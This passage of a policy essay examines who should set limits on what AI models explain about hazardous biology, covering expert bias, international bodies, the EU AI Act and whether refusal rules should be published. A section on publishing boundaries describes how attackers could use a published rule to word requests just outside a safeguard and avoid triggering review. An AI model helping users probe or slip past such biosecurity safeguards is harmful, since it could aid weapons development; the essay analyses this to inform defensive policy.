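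A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the levels to January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it attaches to human cells. The post suggests that BDL-3 or even BDL-4 might have covered much of that work. The outbreak exemption would have helped only after a panel had decided there was a serious outbreak, and the World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. The post's author likes the proposal overall and mainly wants a faster exemption. An automatic exemption might work, such as one covering any newly discovered human virus until the board decided otherwise, but it would also release data on an engineered virus.

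Support for the levels is less settled than some reports suggest. Axios wrote that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. The paper introduces the levels as a way to help design such controls.

The levels wouldn't settle what a chatbot may say, either. Pannu told Axios that the concern was specialised models trained on biological data, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude. An AI company could use the ranking of topics in its own rules, but it would still have to decide how much to explain about each one.

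### How biased are experts about their own field?

There is little direct evidence on whether biologists judge the risks of their own field fairly. A good test would compare how virologists and well-informed outsiders rate the same experiments without knowing whose they were, but no such study seems to be well known. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* asks why reviewers have judged so little research to be of concern, and treats the H5N1 papers as the exception. The small number of papers flagged doesn't show that reviewers were protecting their field, because honest reviewers would also find few problems if dangerous papers were rare.

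Other fields provide better measurements. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), surveyed toxicologists about the risks of chemicals and found that those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government, even though all of them had relevant training. The survey can't show whether the job changed the opinion or people with that opinion chose the job, but in either case a committee drawn from one kind of employer would tend to share the views common there.

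People are also poor judges of their own bias. When Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) asked trainee doctors about drug company promotions, 61% said the promotions didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, cites the historian of science Sheldon Krimsky's observation that scientists typically don't feel susceptible to influences known to affect public officials.

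Biosecurity specialists have interests too, since their funding and influence grow when people worry about biological attacks. The BDL paper discloses that several of its authors had support from Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on catastrophic risks. This doesn't make them wrong, any more than Fouchier's grant made him wrong. But a panel of only biosecurity specialists would probably lean towards restriction, as a panel of flu researchers would lean towards publication.

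### Keeping the expertise and limiting the bias

The obvious remedy is a conflict-of-interest rule, but a strict one would exclude the people who know most. In 2012, few scientists who hadn't worked on flu understood airborne H5N1. A reasonable compromise is to let people with a conflict give evidence and answer questions, but not vote or choose the other witnesses. Osterholm complained about the agenda and the speakers, which a rule covering only the voting members would not have addressed.

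Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than excluding the person who has it, but it may not help much. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

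Mixed panels are better at bringing in missing knowledge. A security specialist at Asilomar could have told Baltimore about the 1972 convention before the meeting instead of after it. But the NSABB was a mixed panel, and there was still a dispute about whether the evidence was balanced. A panel also needs the power to call its own witnesses, and good intelligence if it is to judge what attackers might do.

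Lay members can't tell a decisive laboratory step from a routine one, but they can make specialists explain the difference, and they have as much right as a virologist to an opinion on acceptable risk. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board of residents who were not experts in the subject. After months of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the city made this law in 1977. One case proves little, but it is evidence against the common fear that ordinary people would ban whatever frightened them.

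Separating advice from decision lets specialists say what an experiment would make possible while somebody else decides whether to accept the risk. The United States did this in 2012. According to a press statement from NSABB (2012), the board only made recommendations to the head of NIH and the health secretary, and the health department decided. But NIH was part of that department and had paid for both studies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a better test, that the arbiter should be neither hostile to scientists nor one of their patrons. An AI company that asks outside biologists for advice and then decides for itself has separated the two roles, but it fails a similar test because it sells the model.

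The NSABB published its vote on each paper and the minority's reasons, so anyone could see where the experts disagreed. A company could immediately do the same. Anthropic, for example, could report how many of the experts it consulted on Fable 5's rules disagreed with a rule, and roughly why, without publishing the rule itself.

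## Which international institution could set a boundary for models used worldwide?

Claude and ChatGPT are available in most countries, but a few American companies decide what they may explain about viruses, and the officials who advise those companies mostly answer to the American or British government. A panel of biologists in Washington would also answer to Americans. Sam Altman acknowledged this problem at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). No international body is currently responsible for making these decisions about biology.

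### What a country without a frontier developer can influence

Most countries have no company that trains the most advanced models. They can still punish their own residents for misusing a model, as Britain can under its terrorism law, but this doesn't change the model's answers. They can also set conditions for selling a model on their territory. A country with a large market can get companies to comply this way, but a company might leave a small market instead. A small country that wanted its vaccine laboratories to get fuller answers would have very little to bargain with.

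A country's most practical option is to run an open-weight model on its own computers and choose its own safeguards. This takes engineers and money but does not require a frontier developer. The country could then set a boundary that suits its scientists, but a loose boundary would give attackers another system to try.

Small countries have more formal power in diplomacy, because many international bodies decide by consensus and any member can object. But they need enough delegates to use that power. During talks on biological weapons in August 2026, five small groups met in parallel, while several countries had only one delegate available most of the time.

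The table compares the main institutions that might set a boundary.

| Institution | Who belongs | What it already has in biology | Power over an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 countries | a ban based on purpose | none directly |
| World Health Organization | most countries, but no longer the United States | guidance on responsible research | none |
| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU | shared export-control lists | only through members' national laws |
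| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science | an independent foundation | software for screening DNA orders | none |
| Network of government AI institutes | nine founding countries and the EU | members' own tests of models | none as a network |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | no list | none |
| European Union | 27 countries | legal duties covering biological risk from AI | information requests, model access, restrictions and fines |

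### A treaty that bans by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has the widest agreement. Its members may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explains that the treaty depends on intent and has no list of pathogens or technologies. The ban therefore already covers using AI to design a pathogen for hostile purposes. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) points out that the treaty has no independent inspection body.

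That wording has aged well, but it doesn't help much in writing rules for a classifier, which usually can't determine a user's purpose. The treaty also binds countries rather than companies. Each member must prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, so a government could cite the treaty to justify regulating AI developers, but it would still have to write the boundary itself. India has proposed a national framework that would include identifying high-risk agents and overseeing dual-use research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. If all 189 members adopted such a framework, they would share a procedure, but each could still produce a different list of high-risk agents.

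The treaty also contains a duty, in Article X, that weighs against restriction. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), members must cooperate and make biology as accessible as possible for peaceful purposes, though each country interprets how much that involves. A government whose scientists couldn't get trusted access to an American model might well complain that the United States was neglecting this duty.

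Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would struggle to administer a detailed boundary with the staff they have. In 2018, UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* contrasted the treaty's handful of administrators with the 500 people at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has inspectors. Countries began negotiating a binding protocol for the BWC in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

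A review conference created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group was supposed to finish its report in December 2025 but didn't, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). But the report was further from completion than that figure suggests. The chair had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in any new bodies, and countries can abandon even the agreed paragraphs if they don't adopt the whole report. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The group has one week left, from December 7 to 11.

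AI has come up in these talks mostly as a reason to hurry. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by mentioning reports of AI-designed viruses. The draft report would create a scientific advisory mechanism with a group open to all members, a smaller reporting committee and temporary working groups on particular subjects. One of those working groups could advise on which AI abilities deserve attention. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that speakers at a related event agreed any such mechanism should remain strictly advisory. BWC members are still arguing about what should happen if an expert hides a conflict of interest. The OPCW has a similar board of 25 scientists who serve as individuals, and one of its working groups has already produced a report on AI, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

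In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", which would check countries' compliance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a meaningful opportunity for people who want a stronger treaty. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, is much less hopeful. The United States submitted no working paper in December 2025. At a lunchtime event, an American official suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and improve DNA screening, but he didn't connect AI to verification when he later discussed it. Even a working verification system wouldn't determine what a developer's chatbot should refuse.

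### Guidance, export lists and screening software

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022. The guidance advises governments, laboratories, funders and publishers on how to oversee risky research, but leaves them to decide which research is too risky. UNIDIR describes a newer WHO tool that uses a series of questions to give a country or institution a risk score and suggest what to improve first. An AI company could use the guidance to design a fair review process, but would still have to choose which topics to treat as hazardous.

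WHO has set at least one precise boundary. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus, and WHO recommends that no other institution possess more than 20% of its genome. The two countries, though rivals, have accepted this arrangement for decades. However, it covers a single eradicated virus, and governments have to enforce it themselves. WHO also has less influence over the United States, where most frontier developers are based, since the country left the organisation in January 2026.

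The Australia Group comes closest to having a detailed list that many governments share. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, as an informal meeting of countries that wanted to stop their companies from supplying chemical weapons programmes. Its members now agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, and each member applies them through its own export laws. The group can revise a list without asking 189 countries to ratify the change.

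But an AI company would need to do a lot of extra work to turn the Australia Group's lists into a boundary, because they mostly cover materials and equipment. They include some know-how but exclude public information and basic research, much as the American export rules do. China and Russia are not members of the group. In the BWC talks, importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep control of the decision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists these transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested in August. If the Australia Group wrote rules for AI models, countries outside it would probably see them as another way for rich exporters to limit their access to technology.

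The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a foundation in Geneva, gives DNA suppliers free software for checking orders against risky sequences. According to UNIDIR, the software covers more than fifty sets of regulations, so suppliers in different countries can use it without their governments first agreeing on one list. A similar tool for AI could let developers test a model against several countries' rules and show where the rules differ. It would be harder to build, because a question about vaccine escape can be worded in many ways. IBBIS also has no power to make anyone use its software.

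Unlike most disarmament diplomats, government AI institutes can test models. The institutes of nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024, and one of them, UK AISI, has tested companies' biological safeguards. The network could help by agreeing on how to measure uplift, including which baseline to use. China was not a founding member, and many countries have no such institute.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a dialogue open to every member country. The panel reviews evidence and doesn't write rules. Its mandate is also limited to non-military uses, although hazardous biological knowledge is relevant to both vaccines and weapons. The Security Council can impose legal obligations on countries. In 2004 it required every country to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups and to control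 related materials and technology, but it let each country write its own control list. The United States or China could veto a new resolution setting a boundary for AI.

### What the European Union can require

The EU can give binding orders to any AI developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples include lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the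 models from theft.

The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025. The independent experts appointed by the Commission to lead the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. The Code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. It doesn't define "significantly", so European rules have the same gap as the Frontier Model Forum's threshold.

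Each company then sets its own levels of risk, decides which level is acceptable and explains its reasons to the Commission's AI Office. Legislators have settled the principle, and experts have made it somewhat more specific. The companies still write the list of topics and decide individual requests, and no European official has to approve which biology topics Fable refuses to discuss.

Commission officials can now challenge what the companies have written. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could, for example, ask Anthropic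 for the unpublished rules behind Fable's biology classifier and then test whether the classifier follows them.

These powers would help the vaccine group less. The Commission can act when a model gives dangerous help, because that is a systemic risk, but the Act's rules on systemic risk offer no obvious remedy when a model refuses to help a legitimate scientist. An official who worried only about catastrophe might even approve of the refusal.

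*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers keep "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. Their methods and baselines differ, so officials can't easily compare results. Most evaluations have covered the version a company offers to the general public, and they have covered trusted access less consistently. Officials also see little of how companies handle worrying findings before and after a model's release.

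GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how they withstand attempts at misuse;
- connect each capability threshold to a named response;
- report uplift in a standard format.

The recommendation on trusted access addresses an obvious gap, since a reassuring test of Fable, for example, reveals little about what a Mythos customer could do with fewer safeguards. Specifying the response to each threshold would partly address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's thresholds. A standard format for uplift will help only if companies also agree on a baseline. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* had already found in June that there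 was no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work.

These changes would make companies' decisions easier to check without transferring them to the EU. GovAI has an interest in how the checking develops. SecureBio (2026) reports that it and GovAI belong to a consortium that won a contract to help the AI Office monitor risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio will develop the biological tests, and it had already won a similar contract from the American testing centre, CAISI. American and European officials may therefore come to rely on similar tests without a formal agreement, because few organisations know how to write them. That could produce a shared standard quickly, but the standard would depend heavily on one non-profit's judgement.

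The Act has a gap for specialised biological models. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* (Tech Policy Press) contrasts the Act's evident concern about biology with the Commission's guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. Their criteria are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The protein model ESM3 exceeds the training threshold, at about 10^24 operations, but it generates proteins instead. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act's wording ambiguous and argues that the makers of such models should have to assess and reduce the models' dual-use risks. President Biden's revoked order would have covered a model trained with that much computation mainly on biological sequences.

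European law does not guarantee the same boundary outside Europe. A company may apply one set of safeguards everywhere because it is cheaper, use stricter safeguards only in Europe, or withhold a model from Europe. If the European Commission recalls an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

### Could rival governments agree on a list?

The American and Chinese governments disagree about international rules for AI in general. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Both governments could probably accept that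 principle, since both already belong to the BWC.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington the next day. Axios reported that the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's own statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel would be useful if one country discovered that somebody was using a model to plan an attack, but it is much less suitable for negotiating which questions about viruses a model should refuse.

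The United States and China would find it harder to agree on a precise boundary than on a general ban. If American officials insisted on including an obscure laboratory step, Chinese officials would learn that the United States considered it important, and might wonder how the Americans knew. Either side might also suspect the other of listing things to slow its medical research. In October 2026 a Chinese official accused the United States of double standards on arms control and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). In the same speech he asked for more cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). He would see a list written in Washington as another restriction.

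The United States and China have disagreed even about general principles. In 2021 scientists from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins and a network of science academies wrote the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for biologists' codes of conduct. In the August 2026 BWC talks, the United States wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them. China had originally wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If the two governments can't agree on a sentence about principles that Americans helped to write, they are unlikely to negotiate several hundred detailed examples.

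A short list of things that every model should refuse looks more attainable, since the two countries name similar dangers. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that China's 2025 AI safety framework treats uncontrolled knowledge of biological weapons as a risk. The paper also describes a statement from an international meeting of AI scientists in London in April 2026, which asked governments to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat. China has stayed out of the Australia Group, but since 2002 it has had its own biological export control list, which includes much of what the group's lists cover.

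Suppose three governments want models to refuse 50, 40 and 30 kinds of task, and 12 kinds appear on all three lists. Those 12 could become the common minimum, and each country could keep its other restrictions. The minimum might include practical help with producing a known epidemic virus as a weapon. It almost certainly would not include the vaccine request, so the vaccine group would keep getting different answers from different models.

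The common minimum would still improve on current practice, since Marshall and colleagues found very few prompts that every model reliably refused. It would also be fairly easy to check for models open to the public, since officials in one country can send test questions to another country's model. They couldn't check a model that a government or company kept for its own use.

Russia proposed something like a list in 2022, as part of a binding protocol to the BWC. *Стали известны меры России по укреплению конвенции о запрете биооружия*, an article in the Russian outlet News.ru, reports that it would have covered microorganisms, toxins and equipment. Some supporters of the treaty worry about lists because a country could claim that anything missing from them is allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by combining a ban based on purpose with lists of chemicals, which members can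 change without renegotiating the treaty. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and by November 2019 the convention's members, including Russia and the United States, had agreed to add Novichoks to the lists. Rivals did agree on something precise in this case, but only after an attack, and a list of chemicals is simpler than a list of things a chatbot shouldn't explain.

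### The case that global rules would be too slow or too weak

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, are a discouraging precedent. On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord for two more years, but did not commit to binding rules. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes a critic who counted this as the fourteenth year of talks. It also quotes Meyer, who took part for Brazil, as saying "Diplomats are very slow." He faces the same problem in the BWC working group, and has warned that members may need to write parts of its report so that the 2027 review conference can carry them out at once, because the following conference isn't until 2032. By comparison, Anthropic released two versions of Fable in about two months.

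Slow talks can also produce weak rules. A government that dislikes a restriction can demand a weaker version in exchange for its consent, and a developer could then cite the resulting list as proof that its model was safe. People who share the American government's view would add that national officials can act sooner and know their own companies better.

Slowness matters less for a ban on helping people make biological weapons, because the ban doesn't need revising every time a company releases a model. Countries could agree on the ban and on a procedure for updating a short list, and let a technical body handle the updates.

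Weak treaties can be useful too. CBW Events argues that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit even though it has no inspectors. How much it deserves is hard to know, since many governments may have decided that such weapons were unreliable or not worth the trouble. But a government that wants to regulate AI developers can at least start from a ban that almost every country has already accepted.

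A smaller group could also start on its own. The Australia Group began with 15 countries and the European Commission, and its lists later influenced countries that never joined. The EU and a few governments with testing institutes could likewise agree on a short list of tasks that models should refuse, which the Commission could enforce in Europe. Countries outside the group would have no say in writing the list, and some would object for that reason alone. They might still copy it, particularly if the group published its reasons and let their scientists propose changes.

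## Would publishing a precise boundary help attackers?

Unless a boundary is published, governments can't copy it and scientists can't follow it. But a careful list of the biology that experts most want to withhold might also help someone plan an attack. AI companies mostly publish the principle and keep the details private. There is little direct evidence about what an attacker would learn from those details, so it's unclear whether companies need to withhold them.

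### What an attacker could learn

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard, which are risks from the spread of true information. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can also be hazardous without any details if a skilled person could work them out. An attention hazard can arise when someone points to an idea as especially powerful, even if everybody could already have looked it up.

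A company can forbid a procedure without printing it, so a rule about what a model should refuse needn't contain hazardous data. The rule could still help an attacker by showing which ideas are more likely to work. An attacker would otherwise have to search through many possible ways to do harm. The experts who write a boundary have already done much of this search and discarded many ideas that only sound frightening, so anyone who reads their list can skip that work. The list might also draw the attention of people who hadn't considered biology.

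Readers could also learn where a safeguard stops and word their requests to fall just outside it. Without the rule, attackers can still find the edge by trial and error, but each blocked attempt gives the company a chance to notice them. Suppose a company reviews any account with five blocked requests, and half of a guesser's attempts are blocked. The guesser will trigger a review after ten attempts on average, while someone who has read the rule may never trigger one.

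If people exploit a published edge, the company can move it. It can't take back a ranking that people have already read.

Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In 1942, Flyorov concluded that fission research was valuable because papers on it were missing. Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms, not to measure how common or serious they are, so his paper can't settle how much a company should publish.

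### The al-Qaeda memo

The standard example of an attention hazard is a message about biological and chemical weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, dated April 15, 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that his side had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. The message was among the files on two computers that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office.

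He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

Attackers' own accounts of where their ideas came from are rare, so the memo deserves some weight. But al-Zawahiri may have been wrong about his organisation. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought the group became interested after a Japanese cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

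Attention was also not enough for al-Qaeda to produce a weapon. It started its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion of Afghanistan began.

The warnings that al-Zawahiri described were also very general, so his memo is a better argument against dramatic speeches than against technical rules. It might apply to an AI company's announcement that its new model could help make a bioweapon. But the memo is also relevant to detailed lists, because al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject and found it useful partly because it led him to journal articles and other books. Someone at the same early stage could use a company's published boundary in the same way if it cited the papers behind each rule.

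### The case for publishing

If the researchers behind the vaccine request can't read the rule that blocked their request, they can't change their question to comply or show that the rule is based on a mistake.

People also tend to apply vague rules too widely, as cautious scientists will probably do with the federal policy of July 2026. Engineers can get a similar result when they give a program a vague description of what to remove. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two open-weight models, using broad topic headings and a collection of relevant papers. One model's score on college biology questions barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among the four answers. The team thought a better collection of material to retain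 might have helped, so the broad headings may not have been the only cause.

That experiment is evidence that rules should be precise, but not that they should be published. A company's own classifier will benefit just as much from a precise rule that the company keeps private. Keeping it private hurts people outside the company, including scientists who want to know what they may ask and small developers who have to guess what to leave out of their training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did.

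Supporters of publication can also point to the lists that governments already publish. The US select agent list has been public for decades, and the Australia Group publishes its lists too. One research programme maintains a public list of viruses ranked by threat, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). No publicly known attack seems to have started with someone choosing from such a list.

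This is only weak reassurance, because biological attacks are rare and attackers seldom explain how they chose their weapon. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would not have needed a list to know that anthrax was dangerous. Microbiologists also already knew the dangers of most germs and toxins on the select agent list, and laboratories have to keep those agents secure. But a precise boundary for an AI model would describe tasks as well as germs, and might include dangers that few people had thought of.

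Neither side has strong evidence, but Judge Warren's reasoning in the Progressive case applies here. A company can publish a hidden rule later but can't take back a published one. This favours secrecy about new dangers, but is a poor reason to hide rules about dangers that textbooks already describe.

### One rule at four levels of precision

An invented example shows what is at stake as a rule becomes more detailed. Suppose that greyleaf is an imaginary mould that spoils stored grain, and that farmers control it with a standard treatment. An AI company could write its rule in any of these ways:

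1. **Principle:** the model must not help anyone cause a large loss of stored food.
2. **Broad category:** the model must not help anyone make greyleaf harder to control.
3. **Task description:** the model must not give a working procedure for producing greyleaf that survives the treatment. It may explain how the treatment works and how to test a grain store for resistant mould.
4. **Labelled examples:** "Why did the treatment fail in my barn?" is allowed. "Plan an experiment to produce resistant greyleaf" is for approved users only. Several hundred more requests follow, including many pairs that differ by a few words.

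| Level | What a scientist gains | What an auditor gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | a rough idea of the company's aim | almost nothing to test | almost nothing |
| Broad category | a warning that questions about controlling greyleaf may fail | a subject to test, but no clear way to call an answer wrong | the news that experts worry about greyleaf |
| Task description | enough to plan around the rule or dispute it | a standard for judging most answers | the news that resistance is the main worry, and a rough idea of what gets through |
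| Labelled examples | a reliable prediction for most requests | a way to measure the error rate | a detailed map of the edge |

The scientist gains most from the task description. An attacker also learns something useful from it, but only if the importance of resistance isn't already widely known. If every grain scientist knows that resistance matters, the company loses little by publishing the description. But if one laboratory discovered this last month, the company should probably publish only the broad category and explain the rest privately to people who need it.

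The full set of examples adds less for the scientist and much more for the attacker, especially the pairs that show which small change turns a refusal into an answer. The company could publish some of the allowed examples without the blocked ones. Users can find the allowed ones anyway by asking, and the farmer with the mouldy barn would know that the question was welcome. An auditor needs the blocked examples but could read them in confidence.

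### What the Frontier Model Forum would publish

AI companies have discussed how much to reveal about their biological tests, which is a closely related problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued on March 18, 2025, sorts information about these tests by who should see it.

| Who should see it | What they should normally see |
|---|---|
| The public | the research question, the field of biology, the general method, who took part, which models the testers used, safe examples of tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations |
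| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and analysis, and how the testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | specific weaknesses in a model, the training data used to improve its biology, and private sets of questions |

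A report on a set of test questions should include at least one example question, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. A weakness can be disclosed to a wider audience once the company has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A developer may also want to announce that it excluded a subject like virology from the training data while keeping the data private.

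The tiers depend partly on the results. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous, since outsiders then have a claim to check and there should be less to hide. Both positions make sense, but together they could leave the public with the least information about the models that most need scrutiny.

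The experts also disagreed about the middle tier. Many wanted companies to publish how they had enhanced a model's abilities for a test, but there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because the testers hardly tried to bring it out.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote the tiers for test reports, but a company could also apply them to a refusal rule like the greyleaf rule. The principle and the category would be public. The task description would go only to trusted networks because it resembles a full account of a threat, and the labelled examples would stay private because they form a set of questions. A grain scientist outside those networks would never see the task description, even if the danger was common knowledge. The Forum recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence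 that it is safe, which seems too strict for well-known hazards.

### A public test with private questions

Li and colleagues wanted WMDP to test for hazardous knowledge without publishing that knowledge. They asked specialists to write questions about things that lead up to a hazard, resemble it, or form one part of it. A model that knows the answers probably knows some of the dangerous material too, but someone who reads the questions learns much less. O'Brien and colleagues later used the biology part of the test, WMDP-Bio, to build their filter.

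The specialists first flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those at once. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the whole collection against US export controls. The team also left some areas of dual-use biology out of the plan from the start because it didn't think they belonged in a public document.

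These checks removed 122 biology questions, while the March 2024 version included 1,520. The team kept the 122 private and used them to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. Two models each scored about the same on both sets, before and after the attempt to make them forget hazardous biology. This suggests that researchers can measure dangerous knowledge reasonably well with questions that are safe to publish, at least for multiple-choice tests and the models of early 2024.

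The headings that organise the test are still public, so anyone can see which broad areas worried the specialists. The team accepted this because it thought the listed areas were unlikely to add much risk. Publishing the test also let people outside the team build safeguards and compare them on the same questions. A private test would have kept the headings from attackers, but it would also have been unavailable to outside researchers such as O'Brien and colleagues.

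### Managed access to data

Some research is useless to other scientists without the sensitive part. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker were preparing for a workshop on AI safety. They used AI to redesign a known toxin and checked whether DNA companies' screening would recognise the new sequences. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the sequences passed screening at four companies. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and advised the team not to distribute it.

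The team followed the practice of computer security researchers, who keep a newly found flaw secret until there is a fix. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the screening software. It published the study in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after the improvements were in wide use.

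Publication raised the problem again, because other scientists would need the data and software to check the results, and an attacker might want the same files. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity organisations the team consulted wanted everything published so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team put the sensitive material in the care of IBBIS, the Geneva foundation that gives DNA suppliers screening software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* confirms that the journal took part in the decision to withhold the material.

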